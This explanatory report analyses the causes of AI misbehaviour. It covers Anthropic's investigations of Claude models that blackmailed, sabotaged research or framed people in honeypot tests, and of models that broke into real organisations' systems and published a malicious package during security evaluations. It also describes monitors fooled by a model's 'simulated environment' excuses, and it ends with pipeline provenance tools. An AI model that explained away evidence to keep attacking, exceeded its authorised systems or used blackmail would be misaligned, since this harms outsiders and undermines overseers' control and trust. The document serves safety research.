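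Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, started with three possible explanations. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded behaviour like blackmail. Other training, such as practice at coding, might have generalised badly. Or safety training might have left a gap, so that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on habits from pretraining. They now think the gap was largely responsible and offer four kinds of evidence.

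When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all the safety data was ordinary chats without tools. A model can learn from such chats to refuse a harmful request without learning what to do when it controls an email account. To test whether this gap mattered, the researchers trained the base model of Sonnet 4 to handle harmful requests. In some runs, they added tool descriptions and more elaborate system prompts, although the tools were useless for the task and the users' requests stayed the same. The model's behaviour in tests improved faster in those runs. The researchers call the effect substantial in their introduction and "small but significant" in their results. Because they changed the tools and the prompts together, the tools may not have caused the improvement.

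In another test, where the model could sabotage cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a random name than when it was called Claude, although the rate was still quite high with "Claude". Kutasov and colleagues think that safety training had shaped a character called Claude, and that under another name the model acted as it expected AIs in general to act.

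The name could also have made the model suspect it was being tested. When Anthropic told Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before acting, it blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. A model's written account of its situation may not reflect what drives its behaviour, but a difference this large makes the renaming result harder to interpret.

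The researchers also tried changing the habits directly. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. They then trained the model on ordinary chats. It misbehaved significantly less than a model trained without the stories, even though the stories were not written to resemble the tests.

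Finally, the researchers prepared four versions of a small model and gave each one further reinforcement learning. The versions that started out better behaved stayed ahead of the ordinary version, which also improved. If post-training had been rewarding blackmail, it would probably have made the models worse. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account for the public, adds that misbehaviour fell only slightly before levelling off in a scaled-down run of safety training on a small model. This fits training that neither encourages the behaviour nor does much to discourage it.

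However, both experiments concentrated on safety training and mostly left out training in coding and other skills. They provide evidence against the idea that safety training rewarded blackmail, but little evidence about whether skills training encouraged it. Kutasov and colleagues describe the obvious test for a suspected training environment, which is to train with and without it, but they don't report doing this for the skills training behind Claude 4.

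### What each repair achieved

Most of the repairs were tested on Sonnet 4 with three *honeypots*, scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. In these, it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Added training | What the rate measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 examples of refusing similar temptations (30 million tokens) | Average of three honeypots, Sonnet 4 | 22% | 15% |
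| Similar examples whose answers gave ethical reasons (about 30 million tokens) | Same | 22% | about 3% |
| More examples of that kind (about 85 million tokens) | Same | 22% | about 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | Same | 22% | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewriting step | Same | 22% | 19% |
| Documents about the constitution, with stories of well-behaved AIs | Blackmail only, experimental models | 65% | 19% |

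The 22% is not comparable with the 65% or with Opus 4's 96%, since the models and the tests differ.

For the first repair, the researchers had Claude generate scenarios much like the honeypots and kept the transcripts in which the AI did nothing wrong. For the second, they generated the answers with added instructions, such as to think carefully about an AI's role and to oppose deception. They deleted these instructions before training so that the model would learn to reason this way without being told to.

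In the advice data, the user, rather than the AI, faces the dilemma. In one example, an engineer at a power grid wants automatic defences to act with less human approval. Claude drafted an answer to each question, then reread it alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. Training on the advice data hardly helped without this last step.

Some of these results fit poorly with the simplest version of the gap explanation, that Claude only lacked examples of such situations. If that were so, training on 10,000 close imitations should have filled the gap, but it removed only about a third of the misbehaviour. The advice data worked far better, although it contained only conversations with users and no AI facing shutdown. If there was a gap, it was probably wider than a lack of tool use, and may have concerned how to reason about a conflict between a goal and a rule. Kutasov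 and colleagues also conclude that teaching reasons works better than demonstrating good behaviour alone, but say they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

Training on imitations of a test can also hide a broader problem. Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero for blackmail on the original test. Haiku 4.5's score is weaker evidence than the scores of Opus 4.5 and later models, because Haiku 4.5 also trained on the imitations and they did not.

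Even if retraining legitimately reduces the blackmail rate to zero, that result applies only to the situations tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other kinds of failure in frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

### Why the gap and the habit were both needed

If Kutasov and colleagues are right, the blackmail required a combination of a habit from pretraining, a gap in the chat-based safety training, and the test scenario. The habit alone was not enough, because the safety training had worked well enough while people mainly used Claude for chat. The gap alone was not enough either, because a model without the habit would have no particular reason to choose blackmail, even if nobody had trained it not to. The scenario mattered too, since no model blackmailed anyone without a threat or a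 conflict of goals.

As with the clinic's booking form and feature code, changing either element should then help, and it did. The stories and documents changed the habit without adding better safety chats, while the advice data improved safety training without changing what the model had read in pretraining. But these results come from different experiments, which used different starting models. The reinforcement-learning experiment came closest to testing the combinations on one model:

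| | Ordinary fine-tuning | High-quality safety fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No documents about the constitution | Tested | Not tested |
| Documents about the constitution | Tested | Tested |

Without the missing version, nobody can calculate how much the improvements from the two repairs overlap. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods add to one another, which suggests that each does something the other doesn't.

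Differences between companies' models also suggest that pretraining text alone was not enough to cause blackmail. GPT-4o blackmailed in 15% of runs in the main scenario, Qwen3-235B in 9%, and Llama 4 Maverick in none, although all three were presumably trained on plenty of science fiction. This evidence is weak, because Anthropic had adjusted the scenario to provoke its own models, and a less capable model might fail to identify blackmail as an option.

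### How science fiction got the blame

Kutasov and colleagues write that Claude "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction, but they did not test this. On X, Anthropic went further, saying it believed the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil ...". Leistner (2026), in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, quotes this statement and says Anthropic had found that fictional stories were the reason. The headlines of The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) and Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) also mention only the stories, though The Next Web's article says the explanation may be incomplete.

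The headlines omit the gap in safety training, which is the half of the explanation that Anthropic controlled. The essay *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* objects that this shifts responsibility to people who write about dangerous AI. ("Hyperstition" here means the idea that writing about misbehaving AI helps bring it about.) The essay argues that even if such writing were the source, the company that trained a model on it would be responsible for the result.

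Anthropic's shorter account is better than its post on X. It attributes the blackmail both to the pretrained model and to post-training that was "failing to sufficiently discourage it", and it doesn't blame science fiction. But it no longer lists bad generalisation from other training as a separate third explanation, although the experiments did least to rule it out.

### What a successful repair shows about the cause

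Text-message reminders would probably have reduced the clinic's missed appointments, whatever had caused the increase. If the clinic had introduced them and the count had fallen back to 50, the manager still could not have concluded that a lack of reminders caused the increase, because the clinic hadn't sent any before the increase either. The reminders would have offset the effect of the lost addresses, which would still have been missing.

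The repairs to Claude may have worked in the same way. Adding stories of well-behaved AIs did not remove any stories of evil ones, and the advice data did not add the missing tool use. One participant in the discussion below *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* offers two other explanations that fit the results. Claude may have imitated people who blackmail other people, encouraged by a scenario in which the affair had no purpose except as material for blackmail. Or reinforcement learning may have given it a weak tendency to seek power. In either case, many good examples could have outweighed the cause without undoing it.

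Another participant defends Anthropic's inference on the grounds that the stories improved behaviour and the effect of such documents survived further training. What a model learns from documents can therefore influence how it acts after post-training, which makes a source in pretraining more plausible. This argument is reasonable, but it supports a broader claim than the one on X, because a habit learned from stories about human blackmailers would also come from pretraining.

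The story experiment also lacked a placebo, because its comparison model was trained without any extra documents. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the good behaviour in the stories. Training another model on the same amount of fiction about something else would help to answer this. Canale and Soulis used this kind of control when they reran their agents with the original action. Stories about AIs that behave badly would be even more informative, and OpenAI had published a similar experiment two months earlier.

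### Changing the pretraining data

A more direct test of the claim about evil AIs would be to pretrain two models on the same data, except with text portraying AI as evil removed for one of them, and then give both the same post-training. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did something similar with models of 6.9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading chatbots. For one model, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with negative text about other intelligent non-human beings. They replaced the removed documents, 9.3% of the pretraining data, with other text from the same collection. They trained two more models on the unfiltered data plus about 1% artificial documents, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

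The researchers then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of imagined situations. These questions came in two sets, and the researchers had written the artificial documents to match only one of them.

| Pretraining data | Bad choices, matched questions | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
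| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The second row reports a true ablation of pretraining data, which supports the view that text about AI contributes to bad choices. The ablation can't show that evil AIs in fiction were responsible, because the filter also removed news, research and neutral discussion. The filtered model still chose badly in 31% of the matched questions, so text about AI can't have been the only influence.

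Adding documents about badly behaved AIs raised the rate of bad choices only from 45% to 51% on questions the documents matched, and made no difference on other questions. A model choosing at random would make bad choices 50% of the time, so this one may have lost a slight preference for good actions without acquiring a preference for bad ones. After post-training, it made fewer bad choices than the model trained on unfiltered data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away.

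The advantage of the well-behaved documents lasted through post-training. After the same post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on them chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. A forum summary of *Alignment Pretraining* also reports that harmless extra fine-tuning weakened the effects of post-training and moved models back towards their earlier rates. This fits the idea that a model can revert to behaviour learned in pretraining.

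Each model took about 20,000 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip. This was too much for the team to repeat the runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The models were also too weak to work as agents, so the team could not run the blackmail test on them.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an attempt with a more capable model, similar to its reasoning model o4-mini. Between pretraining and post-training, the researchers trained one version on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs and another on the same amount about badly behaved ones. A third version skipped this stage. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning, without any safety training.

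On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. On a version of the blackmail test, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs did best, but the one trained on text about badly behaved AIs also did better than the one trained on neither. Perhaps, as OpenAI suggests, any discussion of AI misbehaviour makes the subject more prominent to the model. The blackmail result weakens the inference from Anthropic's stories, because a benefit from text about good AIs doesn't imply that text about bad ones did harm.

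During reinforcement learning, OpenAI's models improved on every conversational test except blackmail. This is another reason to test separately whether training in mathematics and coding caused blackmail, though it doesn't show that the training did.

OpenAI only added documents, while Tice and colleagues removed text from the training data of models that could not take the blackmail test. To test both halves of Anthropic's explanation, someone would need to pretrain a capable model with and without text about evil AIs. They would then give one copy of each version Claude 4's chat-based safety training and another copy the improved kind, and run the blackmail test on all four models.

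## Claude models that attacked real systems during tests

In 2026, several Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during security tests that should have had no connection to the internet. Anthropic at first mainly blamed the test set-up, but six weeks later it blamed the models as well. To find out why the models did this, Anthropic's researchers searched their training for a cause. They also edited the transcripts of the failed runs and continued the runs from there, as Ma and colleagues did with failed benchmark tasks.

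### Four incidents in one partner's tests

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents, all in capture-the-flag exercises. In these exercises, a model has to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Before releasing a model, Anthropic uses them to measure how well it can hack. An outside firm, Irregular, built the exercises.

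Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but the practice machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts also didn't specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack. As usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that block hacking in Anthropic's released products.

| Model | Trouble in the exercise | What the model did | How it ended |
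|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable, and the command for giving up didn't work | Broke into an outside organisation's system and read one person's details | It used up its allowance of text |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It couldn't find the flag | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and took users' data | The company's service stopped responding |
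| Mythos 5 | Its plan depended on a public software registry | Published a malicious package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | It ran out of time |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's system | It recognised a real company and stopped |

Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. All the models were still looking for the flag, and Anthropic found no sign that any of them had pursued a goal of its own or tried to hide what it had done.

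### How the first search missed an incident

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents within a day.

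The search relied on AI agents and missed a set of transcripts from test runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed these transcripts in August while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. They included the Opus 4.6 incident from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including reinforcement learning records and tests unrelated to security. A filter for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million of them (1.9%). Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious.

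Finding four known incidents is a weak check on a search, because a search that misses 30% of incidents would still find all four about 24% of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24).

A model reviewing transcripts can also be misled when another model explains in them why its actions are harmless. One of Anthropic's regular monitors flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning, leaving only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. This is masking, because the model's faulty reasoning also hid the harm. But removing the reasoning doesn't always help. With the internal research model, the monitor caught the incident only because the model had written about the harm it was causing.

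### From an operational failure to a failure of the models

On 30 July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a test. The models had been misinformed about the internet, so they "arguably reasonably" mistook real systems for part of the exercise. The company also saw some grounds for optimism because its newest model had stopped once it identified its target as real.

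By 31 August, Anthropic was examining the incidents in more depth, along with a separate one reported by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet in that case too, but the testers had deliberately given it internet access. An accidental connection therefore can't explain everything Mythos 5 did in tests.

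The September assessment still gives the configuration error as the immediate cause, but adds two faults in the models. One is *biased reasoning*, interpreting evidence selectively to justify carrying on. The other is *recklessness*, a willingness to keep trying to solve the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

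The two diagnoses are compatible if the incidents resulted from the internet connection and the model's recklessness together. No model could have attacked a real company without the connection, and a more careful model would have done little harm with it. The choice of root cause still matters because it determines what gets fixed. Disconnecting the exercises from the internet stops them from harming outside systems, but it doesn't make a reckless model safer when someone connects it deliberately.

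### What the models said and what their activations suggested

The researchers relied most on the reasoning the models wrote before each action. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then decided the internet it could see was simulated. Such reasoning is useful, but models don't write down everything that affects their behaviour.

In a second method, the researchers stopped a transcript partway through and asked the model about its situation. In 89% of its answers, Opus 4.7 said its target was a real company, and in 75% it said it had authorisation. When asked who had given that authorisation, it always conceded that its actions were not permitted. The answers depend on how the question is asked. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when asked normally, but 27% of the time when told that its operators wouldn't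 read the answer.

The researchers also examined *activations*, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. One tool turns activations into a written description. Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated at 234 of its actions, and at 44 of these (19%) the description suggested that the surroundings were real. But its descriptions can include made-up details, and Anthropic doesn't report how often they suggest this when a model really is in a simulation. A second tool found words of doubt, such as "perhaps", slightly more often when Mythos 5 was calling its surroundings simulated than in comparable text (11.6% against 8.2%). Anthropic considers these results weak evidence that the model was less sure than it claimed.

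A different comparison gives better evidence of bias. The researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems, compared with only 1% in the original reasoning. For the internal research model, the figures were 66% and 31% during the period when it was trying to work out whether the internet was real.

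Part of this gap may be justified, because the original models had read a prompt saying they had no internet access, which gave them good reason to doubt signs of a real internet. The copies saw each result without that prompt. Giving the copies the prompt but not the rest of the transcript would show how much of the gap came from the false statement and how much from the model's commitment to its plan.

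### Editing a transcript and running it again

The fourth method, *resampling*, is the most direct test of causes. Like Canale and Soulis, the researchers continued a transcript many times from a point shortly before a harmful action, with and without a change. But they mostly changed the evidence or instructions available to the model rather than its action.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Continued without the change | Continued with it |
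|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the systems are real | about 45% | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Reminder of which systems are allowed, just before the next action | 100% | 10% |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | 100% | 60% |
| Internal research model | Neutral words at the start of its reasoning | 94.5% | 86% |
| Internal research model | A statement there that the target is real | 94.5% | 0% |
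| Opus 4.7 | Record showing that the company is years old | 69% | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice on the company's system forbidding access | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | Note from the operator forbidding access | 69% | 0% |

The percentages are comparable only within a model's own tests, and for Mythos 5 only within each kind of change, because the researchers cut the transcripts at different points and counted different actions.

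The first row is evidence against the July diagnosis. If Mythos 5 had attacked because it believed that everything was simulated, weakening this belief should have reduced the attacks. The added signs raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it continued just as often. Its behaviour changed only when one line stated outright that the system was on the public internet. Mythos 5 then never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead. The possibility that the target was fake seems to have been enough for it to continue.

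Opus 4.7's behaviour depended instead on whether it believed it had permission. It already accepted that the company was real, so more proof did not change its behaviour, but telling it that it had no permission did. Most of the runs that continued after this notice only read pages or data.

As a control, neutral words were inserted into the internal research model's reasoning. They reduced continuation by about 8 points, so inserting text has some effect regardless of its content. The statement that the target was real reduced continuation far more.

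Resampling also weakened the grounds for optimism from July. When the researchers reran the internal research model from the point where it had stopped its attack, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns. If each further ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰). But Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, since a model that has found one excuse to continue may keep using it.

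The reminder's fading effect is relevant to another claim from July, that Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had stated which systems were allowed. A reminder only three turns old failed to stop Mythos 5 in 60% of the reruns, so a rule at the start of its transcript, which has almost 1,900 actions, might have faded too. But the rule might also have kept the model from choosing this plan at all, which is easier than getting it to abandon one. Resampling from the middle of a run can't distinguish these possibilities, because the model has already begun to misbehave. The longer reruns are also limited because a second Claude model made up the results of each action, and these may have been unrealistic.

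In one set of reruns, the researchers told the internal research model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had broken. It then gave up in every rerun within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times, but its command didn't work. The lack of a way to quit therefore probably contributed to both incidents, and it is much easier to fix than a model's character.

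### Looking for the cause in training

The researchers focused on biased reasoning, the part of the Mythos 5 incident that worried them most. They built 12 simulated scenarios that tempted models to explain away rules or evidence, ran each one five times per model, and had another model score the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). They also searched reinforcement learning records for milder examples, such as a model concluding that a forbidden shortcut was fine because the tests wouldn't check for it.

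A separate test simulated a capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. The table compares these results for four released models.

| Model | Mean bias score | Runs with severe harm in the simulated exercise | Mild bias late in training | Bad acts excused as "simulated" late in training, in certain computer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | roughly 5 to 6 | 21% | 2.6% | 0.089% |
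| Mythos 5 | 4.1 | 82% | 2.0% | 0.14% |
| Opus 5 | 1.7 | 31% | 2.7% | 0.21% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1.6 | 33% | 2.5% | 0.022% |

Biased reasoning can't fully explain Mythos 5's behaviour. Opus 4.6's reasoning was at least as biased, but it did severe harm about a quarter as often. Mythos 5 may have been more persistent, or better at carrying out an attack once it had found an excuse. The absolute rates of harm are also uncertain, because the model running the test tried to provoke bad behaviour, and the tested models were right when they concluded that the exercise was fake.

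If reinforcement learning had rewarded biased reasoning, such reasoning should have become more common during training. In Mythos 5's training, the mild kind fell from 3.4% of episodes early on to 2.0% late. This is evidence against a general incentive, but an average over all tasks could hide a small group of tasks that did reward it. The classifier also depended on the model writing its excuses down, and Google's accidental training run showed that a fall in written excuses doesn't guarantee a fall in the behaviour.

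The researchers did find a small group of suspicious tasks in which faults in simulated websites and applications made the intended solution unavailable. Models trying to finish these tasks guessed passwords, invented data or reset other people's accounts. Sometimes they wrote that this was acceptable because nothing was real. In one case, Mythos 5 paid for a ticket with a colleague's card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox. Such reasoning appeared in about 0.025% of its training episodes.

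These tasks closely resemble the incidents, because in both the solution was unavailable and the model excused its actions by saying its surroundings were simulated, which was true only in training. Anthropic suggests that a model trained mostly in simulations may assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. But the excuse became less common during Mythos 5's training, falling from 0.65% to 0.14% in the relevant tasks. Late in training, Opus 5 used it more often than Mythos 5 did, yet Opus 5 behaved much better in the simulated exercise. Anthropic doesn't report comparing models trained with and without the faulty tasks, which would be the direct test.

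It did test a related suspicion by changing a model's training. The researchers trained a variant of Opus 4.8 to be more willing to exploit flaws in its tasks, and it attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs. None of the eight released models, including Mythos 5, did so. This shows that training a model to cheat can make it willing to attack outsiders, but not that such training explains Mythos 5's behaviour.

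### The training tasks that Anthropic left out

The best-supported factor in training is Anthropic's decision to leave out a few *alignment environments* it had built, which are reinforcement-learning tasks that teach a model to respect limits. In one kind, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. When Anthropic trained Mythos 5, there was weak evidence that these tasks made models lazy and little evidence that they helped.

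Anthropic trained one version with the environments and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation that the company had seen between training runs, and employees found this version much more usable. Anthropic released it as Mythos 5, but now thinks that leaving out the environments was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misbehaviour.

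The second version also had a changed reward that penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. A model that has learned not to ask might also be less inclined to stop and question whether a target is permitted. Comparing the two versions can't separate the effect of this change from that of the missing environments. Anthropic would also need a version with both the environments and the penalty, and one with neither.

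The published comparison is a different one. The researchers took a copy of the model from midway through reinforcement learning, called the fork point, and compared two models that had continued from there:

| Model | Mean bias score | Change from the fork point |
|---|---|---|
| Fork point | 5.2 | |
| Released Mythos 5 | 4.1 | −1.1 |
| Version trained with more alignment environments | 2.8 | −2.4 |

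This is close to an ablation, and a difference of 1.3 points is substantial on a ten-point scale. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the better model is the unreleased first version or a later experiment with a larger set of environments. If it is the first version, the penalty for questions may explain part of the difference. If it is a later experiment, the result doesn't show what the few environments available at the time would have achieved. Each model seems to come from a single training run, so chance may explain some of the difference.

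Even under the most favourable reading, the bias began before the environments were left out. The model already scored 5.2 when the two branches separated, and its score fell in both. Including the environments would probably have made the bias milder, so their absence is a contributing factor. As with the repairs for blackmail, a treatment that works doesn't show where the problem came from. Resampling the Mythos 5 transcript with the better model would at least show whether that model's lower score meant it was less willing to publish the package. Anthropic ran this test on nine other models but doesn't report it for this one.

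Anthropic concluded that it could not find a single root cause. This is unsurprising because the four incidents involved models that it had trained months apart on different mixtures of tasks. The models also made different mistakes. Mythos 5 explained away the evidence that its target was real, while Opus 4.7 accepted that evidence and assumed that it had permission. The early version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated. The term "biased reasoning" may therefore cover several faults with different origins.

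### What METR has published since

Before publishing the September assessment, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. METR would be able to see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who could share confidential information. The agreement was to run for eight weeks, with an option to extend.

By the beginning of December, METR had not listed any report on the Claude incidents among its research. It had published a brief investigation of the OpenAI incident in August, in which several agents coordinated their attack through an unauthorised message board. Its list of updates also includes an October review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report.

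According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks the central questions for such an investigation are what "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and the conditions of use produced those motives. Anthropic's own search did not answer the second question.

METR may be able to answer this question without being able to publish the evidence. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments, but it gave information about training as an example of what is too commercially sensitive for Anthropic to make public. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, METR could freely share its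 main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

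## Documenting the pipeline from end to end

Even an investigator with an employee's access can examine only what the company has recorded. Since 2018, researchers have proposed standard formats for describing datasets, models and whole systems, and engineers have built tools that record some of this automatically. They hope these records will let someone who sees a failure trace it to its cause.

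### Six formats and the links they leave out

In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues listed questions for the makers of a dataset to answer, such as why they collected it, who labelled it and how they cleaned it. The term "datasheet" comes from the electronics industry, where components have a sheet of specifications. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed something similar for trained models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card describes the model's intended use and gives separate test results for different groups of people, since a good average can hide poor results for some of them.

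Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM extended documentation to AI services that customers buy, each of which may contain several models. Their *FactSheets* (2019) are modelled on manufacturers' declarations that a product meets a standard. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, proposes a document that is updated as the system changes. In it, designers record what the system learns to maximise, why they chose that goal and how they have changed it since.

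*DAG Card is the new Model Card* (Tagliabue, Tuulos and colleagues, 2021) introduces the DAG Card, which a program generates from the pipeline's own code. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a diagram of steps joined by arrows that never loop back. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards with major new models. The cards mostly report tests of the model's abilities, risks and safeguards before release.

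| Format | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A dataset's purpose, contents, collection and cleaning | Which models learned from the data, and with what effect |
| Model card | Intended use and test results by group | The software that serves the model and prepares its input |
| FactSheet | Purpose, performance, safety and security of a service | How a change in one component affects the others |
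| Reward Report | What the system optimises, and changes to it | Most of the data cleaning and serving code |
| DAG Card | The steps of the pipeline and their order | Whatever happens outside that code, such as labelling or another team's pipeline |
| System card | Tests and safeguards before release | Most details of the training data and rewards, and later product changes |

The harm at the clinic came from an unwritten assumption that the booking form would always supply an address. None of the six formats focuses on what each component assumes about the one before it. A datasheet for the training data could have noted that every patient had an address, and a DAG Card could have shown that the feature code sits between the form and the classifier, provided that the form was part of the same code.

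### A wrong prediction traced back through a graph

Provenance tools record the connections between stages directly. Many follow PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard that describes history with entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing, such as a table or a trained model. An activity is something that happened, such as a training run, and an agent is the person or program responsible. Labelled arrows connect them. For example, "used" links a training run to a table, and "wasGeneratedBy" links a model to the training run.

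*Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore, 2025) presents yProv4ML, a software library that writes provenance graphs. A developer adds a few lines to the training script, and the library saves the files, settings and measurements of each run.

The taxi pipeline can serve as an example. Suppose that on Monday night its engineers switch to a better maps service, which returns distances in kilometres where the old one used miles. Shankar and Parameswaran use this mistake to illustrate a corrupted feature. The same night, a colleague updates the cleaning code. On Tuesday, the model gives a three-mile ride a 22% chance of earning a large tip, and the rider tips 25% of the fare. The provenance graph for this prediction has six entries:

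| Entity | Generated by | Which used |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction: 22% | Prediction step | Feature row, January model |
| Feature row, with a distance of 4.8 | Feature code, version 31 | Cleaned ride, distance |
| Distance: 4.8 | New maps service | Start and end points |
| Cleaned ride | Cleaning code, version 12 | Raw ride |
| January model | Training run | January feature table |
| January feature table | Feature code, version 31 | January rides, old maps service's distances |

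An engineer starts with the prediction and follows each branch back to its end. One wrong prediction doesn't prove that anything is broken, so the engineer also traces Monday's prediction for an identical ride, which was 61%. The two graphs differ only in the maps service and the cleaning code.

The graphs can't show which difference mattered, so the engineer reruns Tuesday's ride with the old cleaning code and gets 22% again, then with the old maps service and gets 61%. The last row of the table explains why. The model learned from the old service's distances, which were in miles, so it treats a ride of 4.8 kilometres as one of 4.8 miles. Nobody recorded the units, but a distance of 4.8 for a three-mile ride strongly suggests kilometres.

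The fault is an interaction between the new service and the old model, because either converting the distances or retraining the model would fix it. The engineer can see this only because the graph connects training to serving. The datasheet for the January data and the log of Tuesday's requests would each have looked fine on its own.

### Ranking the suspects

Shankar and Parameswaran wanted to collect such graphs without making a team rewrite its pipeline. In their design, engineers mark each component's code with a short note naming its inputs and outputs, and a tool logs these whenever the component runs. When someone asks about a prediction, the tool searches back through the logs and builds the graph.

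Real pipelines can have thousands of columns, so they also propose a way to rank the suspects. Each column, or group of related columns, gets an error score at each step, which measures how unusual it is compared with its own recent past:

error score = |current value − recent average| ÷ recent standard deviation

The value could be the share of blanks in a column, for example. Apart from a factor that all steps share, the ranking multiplies the scores along the path from the prediction back to each step. Suppose the predictions score 3, the distance feature 4 and the maps service 5, while the cleaned ride scores 0.5 and the raw ride 2. The maps service gets 3 × 4 × 5 = 60, and the raw ride gets 3 × 4 × 0.5 × 2 = 12, because the cleaned ride, which lies between it and the distance feature, looks normal.

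This makes sense when faults absorbed by later steps don't matter. But it also pushes masked faults down the list, because the low score of the step that hides them reduces the rank of everything before it.

They describe one company that was adopting this approach for a mobile app with about 20 prediction tasks, each using some 10,000 features. When a model's accuracy fell, the tool found a growing number of missing values in the user features. For users in one popular region, these features had also stopped changing. The pipeline that produced them had not run successfully for weeks, so the models had little data on people who had just signed up. A backward search works best on a simple chain like this one.

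### Reading the graph from the code

Engineers often don't add notes to their code, so some tools work without them. *Instrumentation and Analysis of Native ML Pipelines via Logical Query Plans* (Grafberger, 2024) describes two such libraries. The first, mlinspect, works out the graph from ordinary Python code and follows individual rows through it. At the clinic, it could show that a filter meant to remove duplicate bookings had also cut the share of patients over 80 from 12% to 7%.

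The second library, mlwhatif, performs ablation by running altered copies of a pipeline, for example without a certain feature or with a different cleaning step, to see how the results change. It saves time by running shared steps only once. Both libraries need code that uses standard operations whose purpose a program can recognise. Users also have to know in advance what kind of error to look for, and Grafberger notes that they usually don't.

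### HawkEye at Meta

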